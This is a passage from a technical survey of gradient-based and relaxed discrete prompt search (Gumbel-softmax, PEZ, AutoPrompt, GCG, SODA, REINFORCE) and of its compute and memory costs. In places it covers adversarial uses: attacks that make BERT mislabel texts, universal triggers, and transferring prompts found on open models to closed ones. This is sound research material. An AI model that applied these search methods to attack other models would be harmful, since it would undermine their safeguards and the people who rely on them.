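Shi and colleagues compared FluentPrompt with projected descent alone, using GPT-2 Large. Each method produced 40 ten-token prompts per task, from four step sizes and ten random starts. FluentPrompt's average accuracy was higher on film reviews (87.5% against 85.0%), Amazon reviews (85.2% against 83.4%) and news topics (73.3% against 69.7%). Its best prompt was more accurate than projected descent's best on Amazon reviews, but slightly less accurate on the other two tasks. FluentPrompt seems to reduce the number of bad runs more than it improves the best ones. Since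 it adds both noise and a fluency term, these figures don't separate their effects.

### Mixtures of tokens

A prompt position can also hold a weight for every token, so that the model receives the weighted average of their embeddings, Σ_v w_v · e_v. Descent on the weights can gradually shift them from one token to another without passing through the points in between one at a time. Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, compute the weights from adjustable scores θ_v with the Gumbel-softmax formula:

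w_v = exp((θ_v + g_v)/T) / Σ_u exp((θ_u + g_u)/T)

The g_v are random numbers from the Gumbel distribution. If we add them to the scores and pick the token with the highest total, the result is the same as drawing a token with the probabilities softmax(θ). The formula replaces this hard pick with a soft one, and the temperature T determines how soft it is. As T approaches zero, the weights approach a one-hot vector. Each update draws new noise and moves the scores downhill:

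θ ← θ − η ∇_θ L( Σ_v w_v · e_v )

A low temperature keeps the mixture close to a real token but makes it hard to change. Suppose only two tokens have any weight, and their totals differ by 1. At T = 1 their weights are 0.73 and 0.27, and the slope of a weight with respect to its score is about 0.2. At T = 0.1 the weights are 0.99995 and 0.00005, and the slope is about 0.0005, roughly 400 times smaller. *GSQ* (2026), which uses the same formula to compress model weights, shows that the gradient shrinks exponentially as the gap between the scores grows relative to the temperature.

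Guo and colleagues used the method to alter individual texts so that a classifier would mislabel them. Their loss also included terms for fluency and similarity to the original meaning. On news articles, BERT's accuracy fell from 95.1% to 2.5%. They warn that tokens drawn from the final distribution may not cause an error even when the search has minimised the loss of the mixture, so they draw repeatedly until one version does.

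### The discretisation gap

This failure is an example of the discretisation gap, the difference between the loss of a vector or mixture and the loss of the tokens it becomes. In the four-token example, a mixture of two-thirds a and one-third c has the embedding (1, 0). Its loss and gradient are both zero, so the search leaves it unchanged. But choosing the token with the larger weight gives a, which has a loss of 1. Drawing a token at random according to the weights gives a loss of 1 two-thirds of the time and 4 otherwise, for an average of 2.

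The mixture's loss is misleading because the model receives one average embedding, which isn't the same as averaging the model's results over several tokens. *Same Tokenizer, Better Tokens* (2026) describes the same problem for mixtures of image tokens. The two averages would agree if the loss were linear between tokens, so the gap comes from curvature, which also causes the errors in the linear estimate of a token swap. *Soft-Di[M]O* (2025) shows that the error from averaging embeddings grows with the variance of the embeddings in the mixture. Concentrating the weights on one token reduces this error but also makes the gradient tiny. The paper also finds that combining Gumbel-softmax with the straight-through trick leaves an error even when the weights are concentrated.

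#### Good vectors near the wrong text

Free vectors can have a large gap too. *Prompt Waywardness* tested how little the nearest text may reveal about a soft prompt. Its method trains a soft prompt on a task while keeping it close to the embeddings of an unrelated text:

loss = (task loss) + γ · (squared distance to the text's embeddings)

The tests covered five classification tasks on GPT-2 Large, with 62 texts that were either instructions for other tasks or random sentences. On film reviews, the soft prompts averaged 91.9% accuracy, compared with 92.4% without the distance term. After projection, 98% of their words matched the unrelated text. Across all five tasks, the prompts matched about 94% of the words and lost less than 2% of their accuracy. A vector that classifies sentiment well can therefore project to instructions for a different task or to computer code.

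The effect was stronger in larger models and with longer prompts. With only four tokens, the overlap stayed below 60%. The experiment shows that a soft prompt's high accuracy is no evidence that the nearest tokens will work. It doesn't show that ordinary training would end up near irrelevant text, because the search for such vectors was deliberate.

*EmbedGrad* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) starts from a written prompt, such as "please reason step by step", and adjusts its embeddings by gradient descent, without converting the result back to text. This raised accuracy on a set of maths problems from 14.7% to 59.0% for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model trained for mathematics, and from 56.2% to 65.3% for a version with 7 billion parameters.

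Every adjusted vector was still closest to its original token by dot product, so projecting the vectors with this measure would restore the original prompt and its accuracy of 14.7%. Some of the improvement may not reflect better reasoning. In over two-thirds of its failed solutions before the adjustment, the smaller model repeated its final phrase until it ran out of space. The adjustment almost eliminated this repetition.

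#### What survives conversion

The nearest tokens are sometimes useful. *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (2021) found that the five tokens closest to a trained vector usually have related meanings, although the nearest tokens of a whole soft prompt make little sense as a sequence. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) trained soft prompts for models that process both images and text. Replacing each vector with the nearest text token preserved only part of the improvement.

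Comparing soft and hard prompts doesn't show whether hard prompts do worse because the search misses good tokens or because no good tokens exist. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) searched for 20 tokens that would reproduce an internal activation pattern and so make a model answer in German. When 20 free vectors replaced the tokens, Gemma-2-2B answered in German for 97% of 30 test prompts and Qwen3-1.7B for 93%, far more reliably than with the tokens. The paper concludes that the search over tokens was the limitation. But free vectors can take values that no token has, so their success doesn't prove that there is a good sequence of 20 tokens for a better search to find.

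### PEZ on image prompts

PEZ is best known for finding a text prompt that makes an image generator reproduce a given picture. For this, it uses CLIP, a model that converts images and text into vectors that are similar for matching pairs. The loss is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the prompt's vector and the picture's vector, so the search doesn't need to run the generator.

Wen and colleagues ran 3,000 steps per image on 100 images from each of four collections: LAION (images from the web), MS COCO (photographs of everyday objects), Celeb-A (portraits of celebrities) and Lexica.art (AI-generated paintings). They gave the resulting prompts to Stable Diffusion and used a separate CLIP model to score how similar the new images were to the originals. One baseline was CLIP Interrogator, which writes a caption and adds phrases from a bank of more than 100,000.

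| Method | Tokens | LAION | MS COCO | Celeb-A | Lexica.art |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projected descent | 8 | 0.689 | 0.669 | 0.595 | 0.702 |
| FluentPrompt | 8 | 0.688 | 0.671 | 0.583 | 0.702 |
| PEZ | 8 | 0.697 | 0.674 | 0.602 | 0.711 |
| CLIP Interrogator | about 77 | 0.707 | 0.690 | 0.558 | 0.762 |
| CLIP Interrogator | 8 | 0.539 | 0.575 | 0.360 | 0.532 |
| Soft prompt | 8 | 0.408 | 0.420 | 0.451 | 0.554 |

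PEZ nearly matched a much longer prompt on three collections and beat it on portraits, for which the phrase bank has few useful words. Its lead over the other two gradient methods was small, at most 0.019. For a photograph of a campfire under the stars, its prompt included "milkyway", "campfire" and some gibberish.

The soft prompt scored well below the hard prompts from all three gradient methods, even though Stable Diffusion and the CLIP model used for the search share a text encoder. Its vectors achieved a low loss but produced poor images. Restricting the search to real tokens evidently helped here, perhaps because it ruled out vectors that matched the picture only by CLIP's measure. Similarly, longer prompts always reduced the loss, but the images stopped improving at about 16 tokens.

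Later methods changed how the search starts and how its result is turned back into text. *Dual Inversion for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) reviews several of them and notes that optimised vectors still often lie in regions of the embedding space with no valid token. One of these methods, *EDITOR* (2025), starts from an automatic caption, adjusts its embeddings, and uses a separate model to translate them into text instead of taking the nearest tokens. From an image made with the prompt "a photograph of an astronaut riding a horse", it recovered "an astronaut rides on a horse in space". *Visually Guided Decoding* (2025) uses a language model guided by CLIP to write the prompt, without gradients, and reports better results than existing methods.

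### PEZ on text classification

Wen and colleagues also searched for ten tokens to put in front of texts that GPT-2 Large had to classify. The table shows accuracy on film reviews (SST-2), news topics (AG News) and Amazon reviews. PEZ ran without a fluency term here.

| Method | SST-2 | AG News | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projected descent | 87.6% | 74.4% | 87.8% |
| FluentPrompt | 88.3% | 74.6% | 87.4% |
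| PEZ | 88.1% | 77.1% | 87.7% |
| Soft prompt | 93.4% | 92.8% | 94.7% |

The three hard-prompt methods performed almost equally on both kinds of review, and PEZ led by 2 to 3 points on news topics. All three trailed the soft prompt, by 5 to 7 points on reviews and at least 15 on news. In a separate test on news topics with four examples per class, PEZ found three-token prompts that scored 74.0%, while the soft prompt scored 79.9%.

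Projected descent appears in the PEZ paper as "AutoPrompt", with "SGD" (stochastic gradient descent) as a subscript. Shi and colleagues had introduced this baseline by removing the noise and the fluency term from their method. It uses the same gradient as the original AutoPrompt, but it takes a small step and snaps to the nearest token instead of testing candidates. The results against this baseline therefore don't show that PEZ is better than the original AutoPrompt.

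Wen and colleagues chose this variant because the original's extra forward passes take a lot of compute. They tried AutoPrompt with a single candidate, and it performed worse than projected descent. But a single candidate gives the search no protection against errors in the linear estimate.

Wallace and colleagues had found the opposite in 2019, with the linear estimate converging faster than projected descent. Their trigger search normally tested at least 20 candidates per position, which may explain the difference.

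### Comparisons with greedy token search

Wang, Wang and Shang (2025), in *Direct Prompt Optimization with Continuous Representations*, made a fairer comparison that included GCG, which ranks tokens by the linear estimate and tests a random selection of the top-ranked ones. They found GCG consistently better than AutoPrompt. They also tested FluentPrompt without its fluency term, Gumbel-softmax, and SGCG, their own combination of continuous and greedy search. The table shows accuracy for GPT-2 Large with 16 training examples per class.

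| Dataset | FluentPrompt, no fluency | Gumbel-softmax | GCG | SGCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 85.0% | 83.9% | 87.6% | 87.4% |
| IMDB | 79.9% | 77.7% | 81.6% | 81.9% |
| Amazon | 83.3% | 79.4% | 84.3% | 86.1% |
| Yelp | 87.1% | 85.0% | 87.9% | 88.3% |
| DBPedia | 46.9% | 50.1% | 67.0% | 70.8% |
| AG News | 54.3% | 56.2% | 75.9% | 76.4% |

GCG beat both relaxed methods on every dataset. It led by a small margin on the four review datasets, which have two classes, and by about 17 to 22 points on the two topic datasets. Results were more mixed on a smaller model, OPT-350M. With that model, Gumbel-softmax beat GCG on DBPedia by 76.8% to 70.7%, but another table in the same paper lists Gumbel-softmax at only 54.6% for what appears to be the same test.

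SGCG keeps adjustable scores for every token at each position, as Gumbel-softmax does. At each step it picks one position, moves that position's scores along the gradient, and draws new noise to choose a token. It then measures the real loss of the new prompt and keeps the change only if the loss is lower than in recent attempts. The scores accumulate information from many gradients, whereas GCG discards each gradient after one step.

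The check matters more than the continuous scores. On OPT-350M, removing the check reduced accuracy from 88.0% to 75.3% on SST-2 and from 84.0% to 68.1% on Amazon reviews, though accuracy on IMDB rose by 2.5 points. With the check, SGCG was usually only slightly better than GCG. Wang and colleagues attribute the weakness of plain Gumbel-softmax to the lack of such a check, which lets the loss rise sharply during the search.

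Gumbel-softmax also did worse in a different kind of prompt optimisation. In *Prompt and Parameter Co-Optimization for Large Language Models*, Bo, Li and colleagues (2025) trained one language model to write a prompt for each question while adjusting the model that answers it. Passing gradients through the prompt with Gumbel-softmax gave clearly worse results than training the prompt-writing model to imitate prompts that had led to correct answers. Bo and colleagues suggest that the relaxation biases the gradient, so the prompts drift away from the best real ones.

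### Recovering the input from the output

Relaxation works much better when the search is for one exact input. In *GPT, But Backwards*, Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2025) tried to recover the text a model had received from its scores for every possible next token. The loss measures how far the model's scores for a guessed input are from the observed scores. Different inputs should produce different scores, so the loss should be zero only for the original text.

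SODA represents each position as a mixture of tokens weighted by softmax(z/T), without random noise. It updates the scores z with Adam, a version of gradient descent that adapts its step sizes. It also shrinks every score by a tenth at each step, resets Adam's running averages of past gradients every 50 steps, and restarts from random scores after 1,500 steps. At each step it converts the mixture to its highest-scoring tokens, runs the model on them, and stops if their loss is nearly zero, so the discretisation gap can't lead it to accept a wrong answer.

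The main test used 10,000 random sequences of one to ten tokens and a language model with 33 million parameters. Skapars and colleagues gave GCG and ARCA (which averages several gradients) about the same computing time as SODA. The table shows how often each method recovered the whole input, either from the scores for one output token or from 25 tokens of output text alone.

| Method | From scores | From text alone |
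|---|---|---|
| SODA | 79.5% | 3.6% |
| PEZ | 14.1% | 0.9% |
| GCG | 11.8% | 1.7% |
| ARCA | 10.1% | 1.6% |

SODA's advantage comes from the shrinking, the resets and a small change to Adam, not from the mixture itself. Removing all three reduced its success rate to 23.4%, about the same as the 24.6% for ordinary gradient descent on free embeddings. Removing only the shrinking reduced it to 20.0%. Shrinking may help by preventing a few scores from growing so large that the mixture settles on the wrong tokens. Ordinary descent on embeddings also beat PEZ, so taking the gradient at the nearest token didn't help in this task.

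SODA recovered fewer inputs as they got longer. It recovered every input of up to three tokens, 66.0% of those with eight and 13.6% of those with ten. On Qwen-2.5-3B, a model about 90 times larger, it recovered 42.4% of five-token inputs and none with ten. Natural text was easier to recover than random tokens, with a success rate of 95.7% on children's stories like those in the small model's training data.

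One can also train a second model to guess the input without a search. Skapars and colleagues trained one that recovered only 3.9% of the random inputs from scores. *PTP* (2026) trains such a model to read a response backwards and write the prompt in reverse order. Running the original model on the guessed prompt then shows whether it produces the same response.

When only the output text is available, many different inputs can give the same result, so the loss no longer identifies the original. All the methods did badly in this setting, and GCG overtook PEZ. Searching for a classification prompt is closer to this setting, since many prompts can work and the loss doesn't identify a single one. SODA's result from scores is therefore weak evidence that a better relaxation would also close the gap with greedy search on classification.

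## What the search costs in computation, memory and access

Greedy token search usually beat the relaxed methods at classification, but it has to run the model on every candidate it tests, while PEZ doesn't test candidates at all. The backward pass is a small part of the greedy search's computation, but it limits who can run the search because it needs extra memory and access to the model's internals.

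### Counting the operations in one step

Most of a language model's arithmetic consists of multiplying vectors by matrices of weights. In a forward pass, each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition per token. A model with P parameters therefore needs about 2P operations per token, or 2PN for a batch of N tokens. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) used this estimate and estimated that the backward pass in training takes about twice as many operations, or 4PN.

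Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* shows why it is twice as much. Suppose a layer computes y = Wx, where W is an n × n matrix. This takes n² multiply-adds. In the backward pass, the layer receives ȳ, the gradient of the loss with respect to its output, and training computes two things from it:

x̄ = Wᵀȳ  (gradient for the layer's input, n² multiply-adds)

W̄ = ȳxᵀ  (gradient for the weights, n² multiply-adds)

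The layer below needs x̄ to continue the backward pass. Prompt search never changes the weights, so it can skip W̄, which is used only to update them. This reduces the backward pass from 4PN operations to about 2PN, the same as a forward pass, but only if the user switches off weight gradients in the software.

This count leaves out the part of attention that multiplies activations by other activations. *CWM* (2025) estimates that the backward pass through these products takes twice as much computation as the forward pass. Keeping the weights fixed doesn't reduce the backward computation, because neither factor is a weight. The omission hardly matters for short texts, since these products add about 1% to the computation of the forward pass when RoBERTa-large reads 64 tokens.

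An AutoPrompt step runs one forward and one backward pass to get the gradient, then k forward passes to test the candidates. If both batches contain N tokens, the cost is

2PN + 2PN + 2kPN = (4 + 2k)PN

| Search step | Operations | Share of the backward pass |
|---|---|---|
| PEZ, no candidates | 4PN | 50% |
| AutoPrompt, k = 10 | 24PN | 8% |
| AutoPrompt, k = 100 | 204PN | 1% |
| Testing all of 50,000 tokens | 100,000PN | none |

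Testing the whole vocabulary at one position takes about 4,200 times as much computation as a step with ten candidates. The linear estimate makes that unnecessary and takes very little computation itself. Ranking |V| tokens with d-dimensional embeddings takes |V| dot products, or about 2|V|d operations. For RoBERTa-large, with about 50,000 tokens and 1,024-dimensional embeddings, that is 0.1 billion operations, compared with 0.7 billion for a forward pass on a single token. Shin and colleagues point out that the ranking needs as many multiplications as the model's last layer, which scores every token in the vocabulary as a possible output.

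The 2019 trigger search tests candidates at every position in each round, so each round requires more computation. For a three-word trigger with 20 candidates per position, a round requires 124PN with a beam of 1 and 444PN with a beam of 5. Wallace and colleagues, who had few GPUs, mostly used a beam of 1.

### From operations to hours

The running time is the number of operations divided by the speed the hardware actually reaches, which is how EleutherAI's *transformer math* calculates it for training. An Nvidia H100 can perform at most about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, according to *Resource Accounting for Transformer Models*. Real programs are slower because the GPU often waits for data. *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues, 2022) reports 54.2% of peak speed on an older GPU, the A100, in a carefully tuned training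 run.

The table assumes that the H100 runs at 40% of its peak speed, or about 400 trillion operations per second. Each batch has 32 texts of about 64 tokens including the prompt, so N is roughly 2,000, and the search runs for 1,000 steps. RoBERTa-large has 355 million parameters. The larger model has 8 billion parameters and a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, like Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model from 2025.

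| Candidates per step | RoBERTa-large | 8-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| None (PEZ) | 7 seconds | 3 minutes |
| 10 | 43 seconds | 16 minutes |
| 100 | 6 minutes | 2.3 hours |
| Whole vocabulary | 49 hours | 3,300 hours |

These times are close to the minimum for the settings, and they grow in proportion to the amount of text in each batch. Reported searches took much longer. Shin and colleagues needed two days on eight Nvidia 2080 Ti GPUs to tune AutoPrompt on film reviews. They tried 24 combinations of two candidate set sizes, three numbers of label tokens and four prompt lengths, which took 384 GPU-hours in total, or 16 per combination. The 2080 Ti is a consumer card from 2018 and far slower than an H100.

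*Accelerating Greedy Coordinate Gradient and General Prompt Optimization via Probe Sampling* (2024) timed AutoPrompt with RoBERTa-large on a single A100. One step took 228.4 seconds on film reviews and 42.7 seconds on sentence pairs. At the film-review rate, the 180 steps in AutoPrompt's example command would take more than 11 hours.

The A100 is about a third as fast as the H100, so by the estimate above, a step with 100 candidates should take only about one second on an A100. Testing each candidate on many more than 32 texts would explain part of the difference. Running a small model on short texts can also leave most of a GPU idle, and 32-bit arithmetic is slower than 16-bit. Timing a few steps is therefore a more reliable way to plan a search than counting operations alone.

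PEZ is also quick in practice. Wen and colleagues report that a run on GPT-2 Large with two or four examples per class takes about five minutes. But an AutoPrompt step usually achieves more than a PEZ step, so comparing the methods at equal numbers of steps understates the computation PEZ needs. Their longer PEZ runs had 5,000 steps, which take as much computation as 833 AutoPrompt steps with ten candidates or 98 with a hundred.

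### What the backward pass has to store

A model running only a forward pass can discard a layer's activations as soon as the next layer has used them. A backward pass visits the layers in reverse order and needs many of those activations again, so the model must keep them in memory until then.

Korthikanti and colleagues worked out how much memory this takes in training. Let s be the number of tokens per text, b the number of texts, h the length of the vector that represents each token inside the model, and a the number of attention heads, which are copies of the attention mechanism that run side by side. With 16-bit numbers, each layer stores

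sbh · (34 + 5as/h) bytes

Prompt search needs less memory than training. In the backward pass, a layer that computes y = Wx uses its input x only to find the gradient for W. Prompt search keeps W fixed, so the layer doesn't have to store x. The search can also run without dropout, a training technique that switches off activations at random and requires storing which ones were switched off. Applying these savings to each item in Korthikanti and colleagues' list gives the following totals.

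| Stored in each layer | Training | Prompt search |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs to weight matrices | 14sbh | 0 |
| Queries, keys and values for attention | 6sbh | 6sbh |
| Input to the activation function | 8sbh | 8sbh |
| Inputs to layer normalisation | 4sbh | 4sbh |
| Attention weights | 4as²b | 2as²b |
| Dropout records | 2sbh + as²b | 0 |
| Total | sbh · (34 + 5as/h) | sbh · (18 + 2as/h) |

For short texts, prompt search stores a little over half as much data as training. *Block Selective Reprogramming for On-device Training of Vision Transformers* (2024) measured a similar ratio in a small image model, where a block stored about 5.5 MB with trainable weights and 2.9 MB with fixed weights.

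The saving is smaller for long texts. *Make Pre-trained Model Reversible* (2023) tested several methods that train less than 1% of the parameters, including soft prompts, on BERT with texts of 512 tokens. All of them needed more than 75% of the activation memory of full fine-tuning. The formula explains why the saving is so small. With BERT's 12 heads, h = 768 and s = 512, as/h is 8 and the training total is 74sbh. More than half of that comes from the attention weights, whose number grows with the square of the text's length. Freezing the weight matrices removes only 14sbh, which leaves 81% of the total.

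With the batch from the example above, prompt search on RoBERTa-large, which has 24 layers, stores about 1 GB of activations and 0.7 GB of weights. The model with 8 billion parameters needs roughly 6 GB for activations, though this is approximate because newer models have slightly different layers. Those activations and the model's 16 GB of weights fit easily on an H100 with 80 GB of memory. But if each of the 32 texts had 1,000 tokens, this model's activations alone would take about 160 GB.

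The simplest way to reduce memory use is to process the texts in smaller groups and average their gradients, which gives the same result with no extra arithmetic. One text of 1,000 tokens needs only about 5 GB, so memory limits text length more than batch size.

#### Recomputing instead of storing

A program can also store only the input to each layer and recompute everything else when the backward pass reaches that layer. For the batch of long texts, this reduces the activations from 160 GB to about 14 GB but requires one more forward pass. *Cosmos 3* (2026) gives the increase in training operations as roughly 33%, which fits the count above, since the extra pass raises 6PN to 8PN. Korthikanti and colleagues measured 30–40% more time.

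The relative increase is much smaller for AutoPrompt. Recomputing adds 2PN, which raises a step with ten candidates from 24PN to 26PN, or by 8%, and a step with a hundred candidates by 1%. The same addition raises a PEZ step from 4PN to 6PN, or by 50%. A greedy search can therefore almost always recompute with little extra computation.

Programs can reduce the extra work by recomputing only some activations. Korthikanti and colleagues recompute the attention weights, which take up a lot of memory but need little arithmetic to recompute. This, together with a better way of dividing activations among GPUs, cut activation memory to a fifth and removed over 90% of the time that recomputation had added.

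#### Slopes without a backward pass

Forward-mode differentiation computes slopes during a forward pass. It finds how the loss changes along one chosen direction and stores almost no activations. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) estimates that each direction takes about as much computation as 1.5 to 3 forward passes.

Forward-mode differentiation is poorly suited to prompt search. The gradient at one position of RoBERTa-large has 1,024 entries, so the search would need 1,024 passes to compute it. Computing only the slope towards a single replacement token would take more computation than testing that token directly.

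### Models that don't fit on one GPU

The weights of Llama 3.1 405B take up about 810 GB at 16 bits each, so the model needs at least eleven 80 GB GPUs before it stores any activations. One way to divide it is tensor parallelism, which gives each GPU a part of every weight matrix. With t GPUs, Korthikanti and colleagues calculate that training then stores

sbh · (10 + 24/t + 5as/(ht)) bytes

per layer on each GPU. The 10 doesn't shrink, because every GPU keeps its own copy of some activations. With eight GPUs, the part that doesn't depend on attention weights falls from 34 to 13, not to 4.25. Korthikanti and colleagues removed this duplication by also dividing the text among the GPUs for the operations that treat each token separately, and then the whole total does fall by a factor of t.

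The GPUs must also exchange results within each layer, twice in the forward pass and twice more in the backward pass. A system set up only to run a model has no code for the backward exchanges. The search needs about the same arrangement of GPUs as running the model, with some extra memory for activations.

Fine-tuning all the weights is much more demanding. It stores a gradient for every weight and the training algorithm's running averages, often in higher precision than the weights. According to Thinking Machines, it usually takes about ten times as many GPUs as generating text with the same model.

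### Software and services without gradients

Many people run open-weight models in inference engines such as vLLM and SGLang, which are designed to generate text quickly for many users. These engines gain speed partly by discarding the intermediate results that a backward pass would need. To run a gradient-based search, the user has to load the model into a training framework such as PyTorch, which is usually slower at forward passes. The user could compute gradients in PyTorch and test candidates in the inference engine, but would then need to hold two copies of the weights.

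The lack of gradients from commercial interfaces is harder to get around than limits on memory or computation. With ten candidates, the backward pass, which computes the gradients, is only 8% of the computation, but without it the search can't rank the tokens to choose which ten to test. An outsider can find a prompt on an open model and try it on the closed one, or use a method that needs no gradients.

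### Making the tests cheaper

Most of a greedy search's computation goes into testing candidates, so the most useful speed-ups reduce the number or the cost of these tests.

#### Filtering with a smaller model

Probe sampling uses a small draft model to reject poor candidates before the target model sees them. Each step works as follows:

1. The draft model measures the loss of every candidate.
2. The target model measures the loss of a few randomly chosen candidates, the probe set.
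3. The method compares how the two models rank the probe set, using Spearman's rank correlation α, which is 1 when the rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated.
4. The target model tests the candidates that the draft model liked best. With B candidates in total, it tests (1 − α)B/R of them, where R is a fixed number such as 8.
5. The search keeps the candidate with the lowest loss under the target model, from either group.

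The method therefore tests fewer candidates on the target model when the draft model agrees with it more closely. This is measured at each step because the agreement can change a lot from one set of candidates to the next.

AutoPrompt ran 1.8 times as fast on both tasks with RoBERTa-base as the draft model for RoBERTa-large. A step on film reviews took 127.2 seconds instead of 228.4, and accuracy fell from 91.4% to 90.6%. A step on sentence pairs took 23.6 seconds instead of 42.7, and accuracy fell from 69.3% to 68.9%.

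The draft model's size limits the speedup. RoBERTa-base has about 125 million parameters, so one of its forward passes takes 35% as much computation as one by RoBERTa-large. It still has to test every candidate, and testing 100 takes as much computation as 35 tests on the large model. If the large model then tests a dozen candidates, the total is equivalent to 47 large-model tests instead of 100, so the search could run at most about twice as fast. If the target model has billions of parameters, the draft model can be much smaller relative to it, which allows a larger speedup.

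#### Giving up early on bad candidates

A search can also stop testing a candidate once it looks bad. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Prompt Optimization Through the Lens of Best Arm Identification*, study how to choose the best prompt from a ready-made pool when testing uses a lot of resources. The same thinking applies to AutoPrompt's candidate set. Suppose a search tests 100 candidates on 4 texts and keeps the better half, tests those 50 on 4 more texts and keeps 25, tests those on 8 more and keeps 12, and tests the last 12 on another 16. This takes 992 model runs, each on one text, compared with 3,200 for testing every candidate on all 32 texts. However, a good candidate may do badly on the first four texts and be dropped.

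#### Reusing work on unchanged text

Candidates at one position differ by a single token, so they may share much of the computation. In a left-to-right model, a token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it. If the prompt follows the input text, as in AutoPrompt's template, the model can process the text once, store its keys and values (the vectors that later tokens use in attention), and reuse them for every candidate.

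If a 54-token text is followed by 10 trigger tokens and the keys and values of earlier tokens are stored, each test has to process only the changed token and those after it, an average of 5.5 tokens instead of 64. With 100 candidates, this reduces the computation for the tests from 200PN to about 17PN, and the results are the same apart from rounding. The stored keys and values for 2,000 tokens take about 0.3 GB in Qwen3-8B. The backward pass also needs less computation, because the trigger tokens don't affect the activations of earlier tokens, so the gradient doesn't have to pass through those activations.

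How much this saves depends on the order of the prompt and the text. Universal triggers come before the text, so each swap changes the activations of everything that follows and leaves almost nothing to reuse. BERT and RoBERTa read in both directions, so a swap anywhere changes the activations of every token, and the technique would not have helped in the original AutoPrompt experiments.

#### Predicting the gradient

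*Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues, 2026) replaces the backward pass with a linear prediction of the gradient from the model's activations. Attacks run much faster but succeed less often. This helps most when a method tests no candidates. In a greedy search with ten candidates, removing the backward pass would save at most 8% of the arithmetic, though it would also save the memory that pass needs.

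### One-off and lasting costs

Finding a prompt often takes more computation than fine-tuning on the same data. A fine-tuning step takes 6PN operations, so an AutoPrompt step takes as much computation as 4 fine-tuning steps when it tests ten candidates and 34 when it tests a hundred. With ten candidates, a search of 1,000 steps would take as much computation as 4,000 fine-tuning steps, enough to go through the roughly 67,000 training sentences of SST-2 almost twice.

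The difference is larger with little data. In their small-sample tests, Shin and colleagues fine-tuned for 20 passes through the data. With 1,000 examples and batches of 32, that is 625 steps, which take as much arithmetic as 156 AutoPrompt steps with the ten candidates they used in the same tests. Any advantage AutoPrompt has with so little data is in accuracy or stability.

Searching for a prompt takes less memory than fine-tuning, and the result takes less storage. Shin and colleagues note that fine-tuning produces a separate large model for every task, whereas a prompt is a few words that any copy of the original model can use. That advantage has shrunk since 2020. LoRA, now the most common way to fine-tune with fewer resources, leaves the original weights fixed and trains small additional matrices. Thinking Machines calculates that a LoRA training step takes slightly more than two-thirds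 of the arithmetic of full fine-tuning, about the same as a PEZ step. The smallest version for Llama 3.1 8B has 3 million parameters, or about 6 MB, and one server can use many such additions at once.

A prompt also has a cost that fine-tuning avoids, since the model has to read it with every request. Each extra token costs about 2P operations. If a search takes S steps and finds a prompt of T tokens, reading the prompt has used as much computation as the search after

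(2 + k) · N · S / T requests

With ten candidates per step, 2,000 tokens per batch and 1,000 steps, searching for a ten-token prompt takes as much computation as reading that prompt in 2.4 million requests. This number doesn't depend on the size of the model, which affects both computations equally. For a research project, the search is nearly all of the computation, while for a busy service, reading the prompt soon takes more.

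A short prompt found by search can save computation when it replaces a long one written by hand. If ten tokens replace a 500-token instruction, each request has 490 fewer tokens to process, and after about 49,000 requests the computation saved equals what the search used. The saving is smaller if the long instruction comes before the user's text in a left-to-right model, because the service can then store the instruction's keys and values and reuse them for every request.

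## Learning to write prompts by reinforcement learning

Most of the methods so far guide their search by backpropagating through the target model. Reinforcement learning avoids this by training a policy, usually a small neural network, that assigns a probability to every possible prompt. Training raises a prompt's probability when the target's output for it earns a high reward.

### A gradient that needs only rewards

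Let π_θ(z) be the probability that a policy with weights θ writes the prompt z, and let R(z) be the reward for that prompt. Training tries to maximise the expected reward:

J(θ) = Σ_z π_θ(z) · R(z)

The policy's weights affect only the probabilities, so the derivative leaves R(z) as it is. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019) derives the result from the identity ∇π = π · ∇ log π:

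∇J = Σ_z R(z) · ∇π_θ(z) = E[ R(z) · ∇ log π_θ(z) ]

This is the score-function gradient, also known as REINFORCE. The search estimates it by sampling prompts from the policy, measuring their rewards and averaging R(z) · ∇ log π_θ(z) over the samples. A backward pass through the policy gives ∇ log π_θ(z). The target model is used only to get R(z), so black-box access is enough.

The score-function gradient works for discrete choices and is unbiased under mild conditions, but it can have high variance, as *Extending Pathwise Gradients to Discrete Random Variables via Finite-Order Relaxation* (2026) notes. By contrast, the linear estimate of a token swap has little noise, but curvature can make it systematically wrong.

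A small example shows how noisy the gradient estimate can be. Suppose the policy chooses between prompts A and B using a softmax over two scores, which start out equal. The target's accuracy is 0.8 with A and 0.6 with B. The slope of log π with respect to A's score is 0.5 if the policy chooses A and −0.5 if it chooses B, so one sample gives an estimate of either 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 or 0.6 × (−0.5) = −0.3. Their average, 0.05, is the correct gradient, but each estimate is off by 0.35, seven times the gradient, and half of them have the wrong sign. Averaging about 50 samples would reduce the noise to the size of the gradient.

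The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline b, such as the average reward:

∇J = E[ (R(z) − b) · ∇ log π_θ(z) ]

Subtracting the baseline b leaves the expected gradient unchanged, because ∇ log π_θ(z) averages to zero. With b = 0.7, both samples in the example give exactly 0.05. The noise vanishes only because there are two prompts and their rewards are exact. In a real search, each reward is for a whole prompt, so it doesn't show which of five tokens helped. A backward pass through the target model gives a separate slope for every token at every position.

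### Objectives that have no slope

Reinforcement learning can use any measurable quantity as its reward, including accuracy. Gradient search can't optimise accuracy directly, because a tiny change in an embedding almost never alters the number of correct answers, so the gradient is zero nearly everywhere. It uses the log loss instead, which can favour a different prompt. Suppose one prompt gives the correct label a probability of 0.51 on each of three texts in a two-class task. All three answers are right, and the average loss is 0.67. Another prompt gives probabilities of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.40. Its average loss is only 0.31, but it gets one text wrong. A greedy search could test its candidates by accuracy, since that takes only forward passes, but it would still pick those candidates using a linear estimate of the loss.

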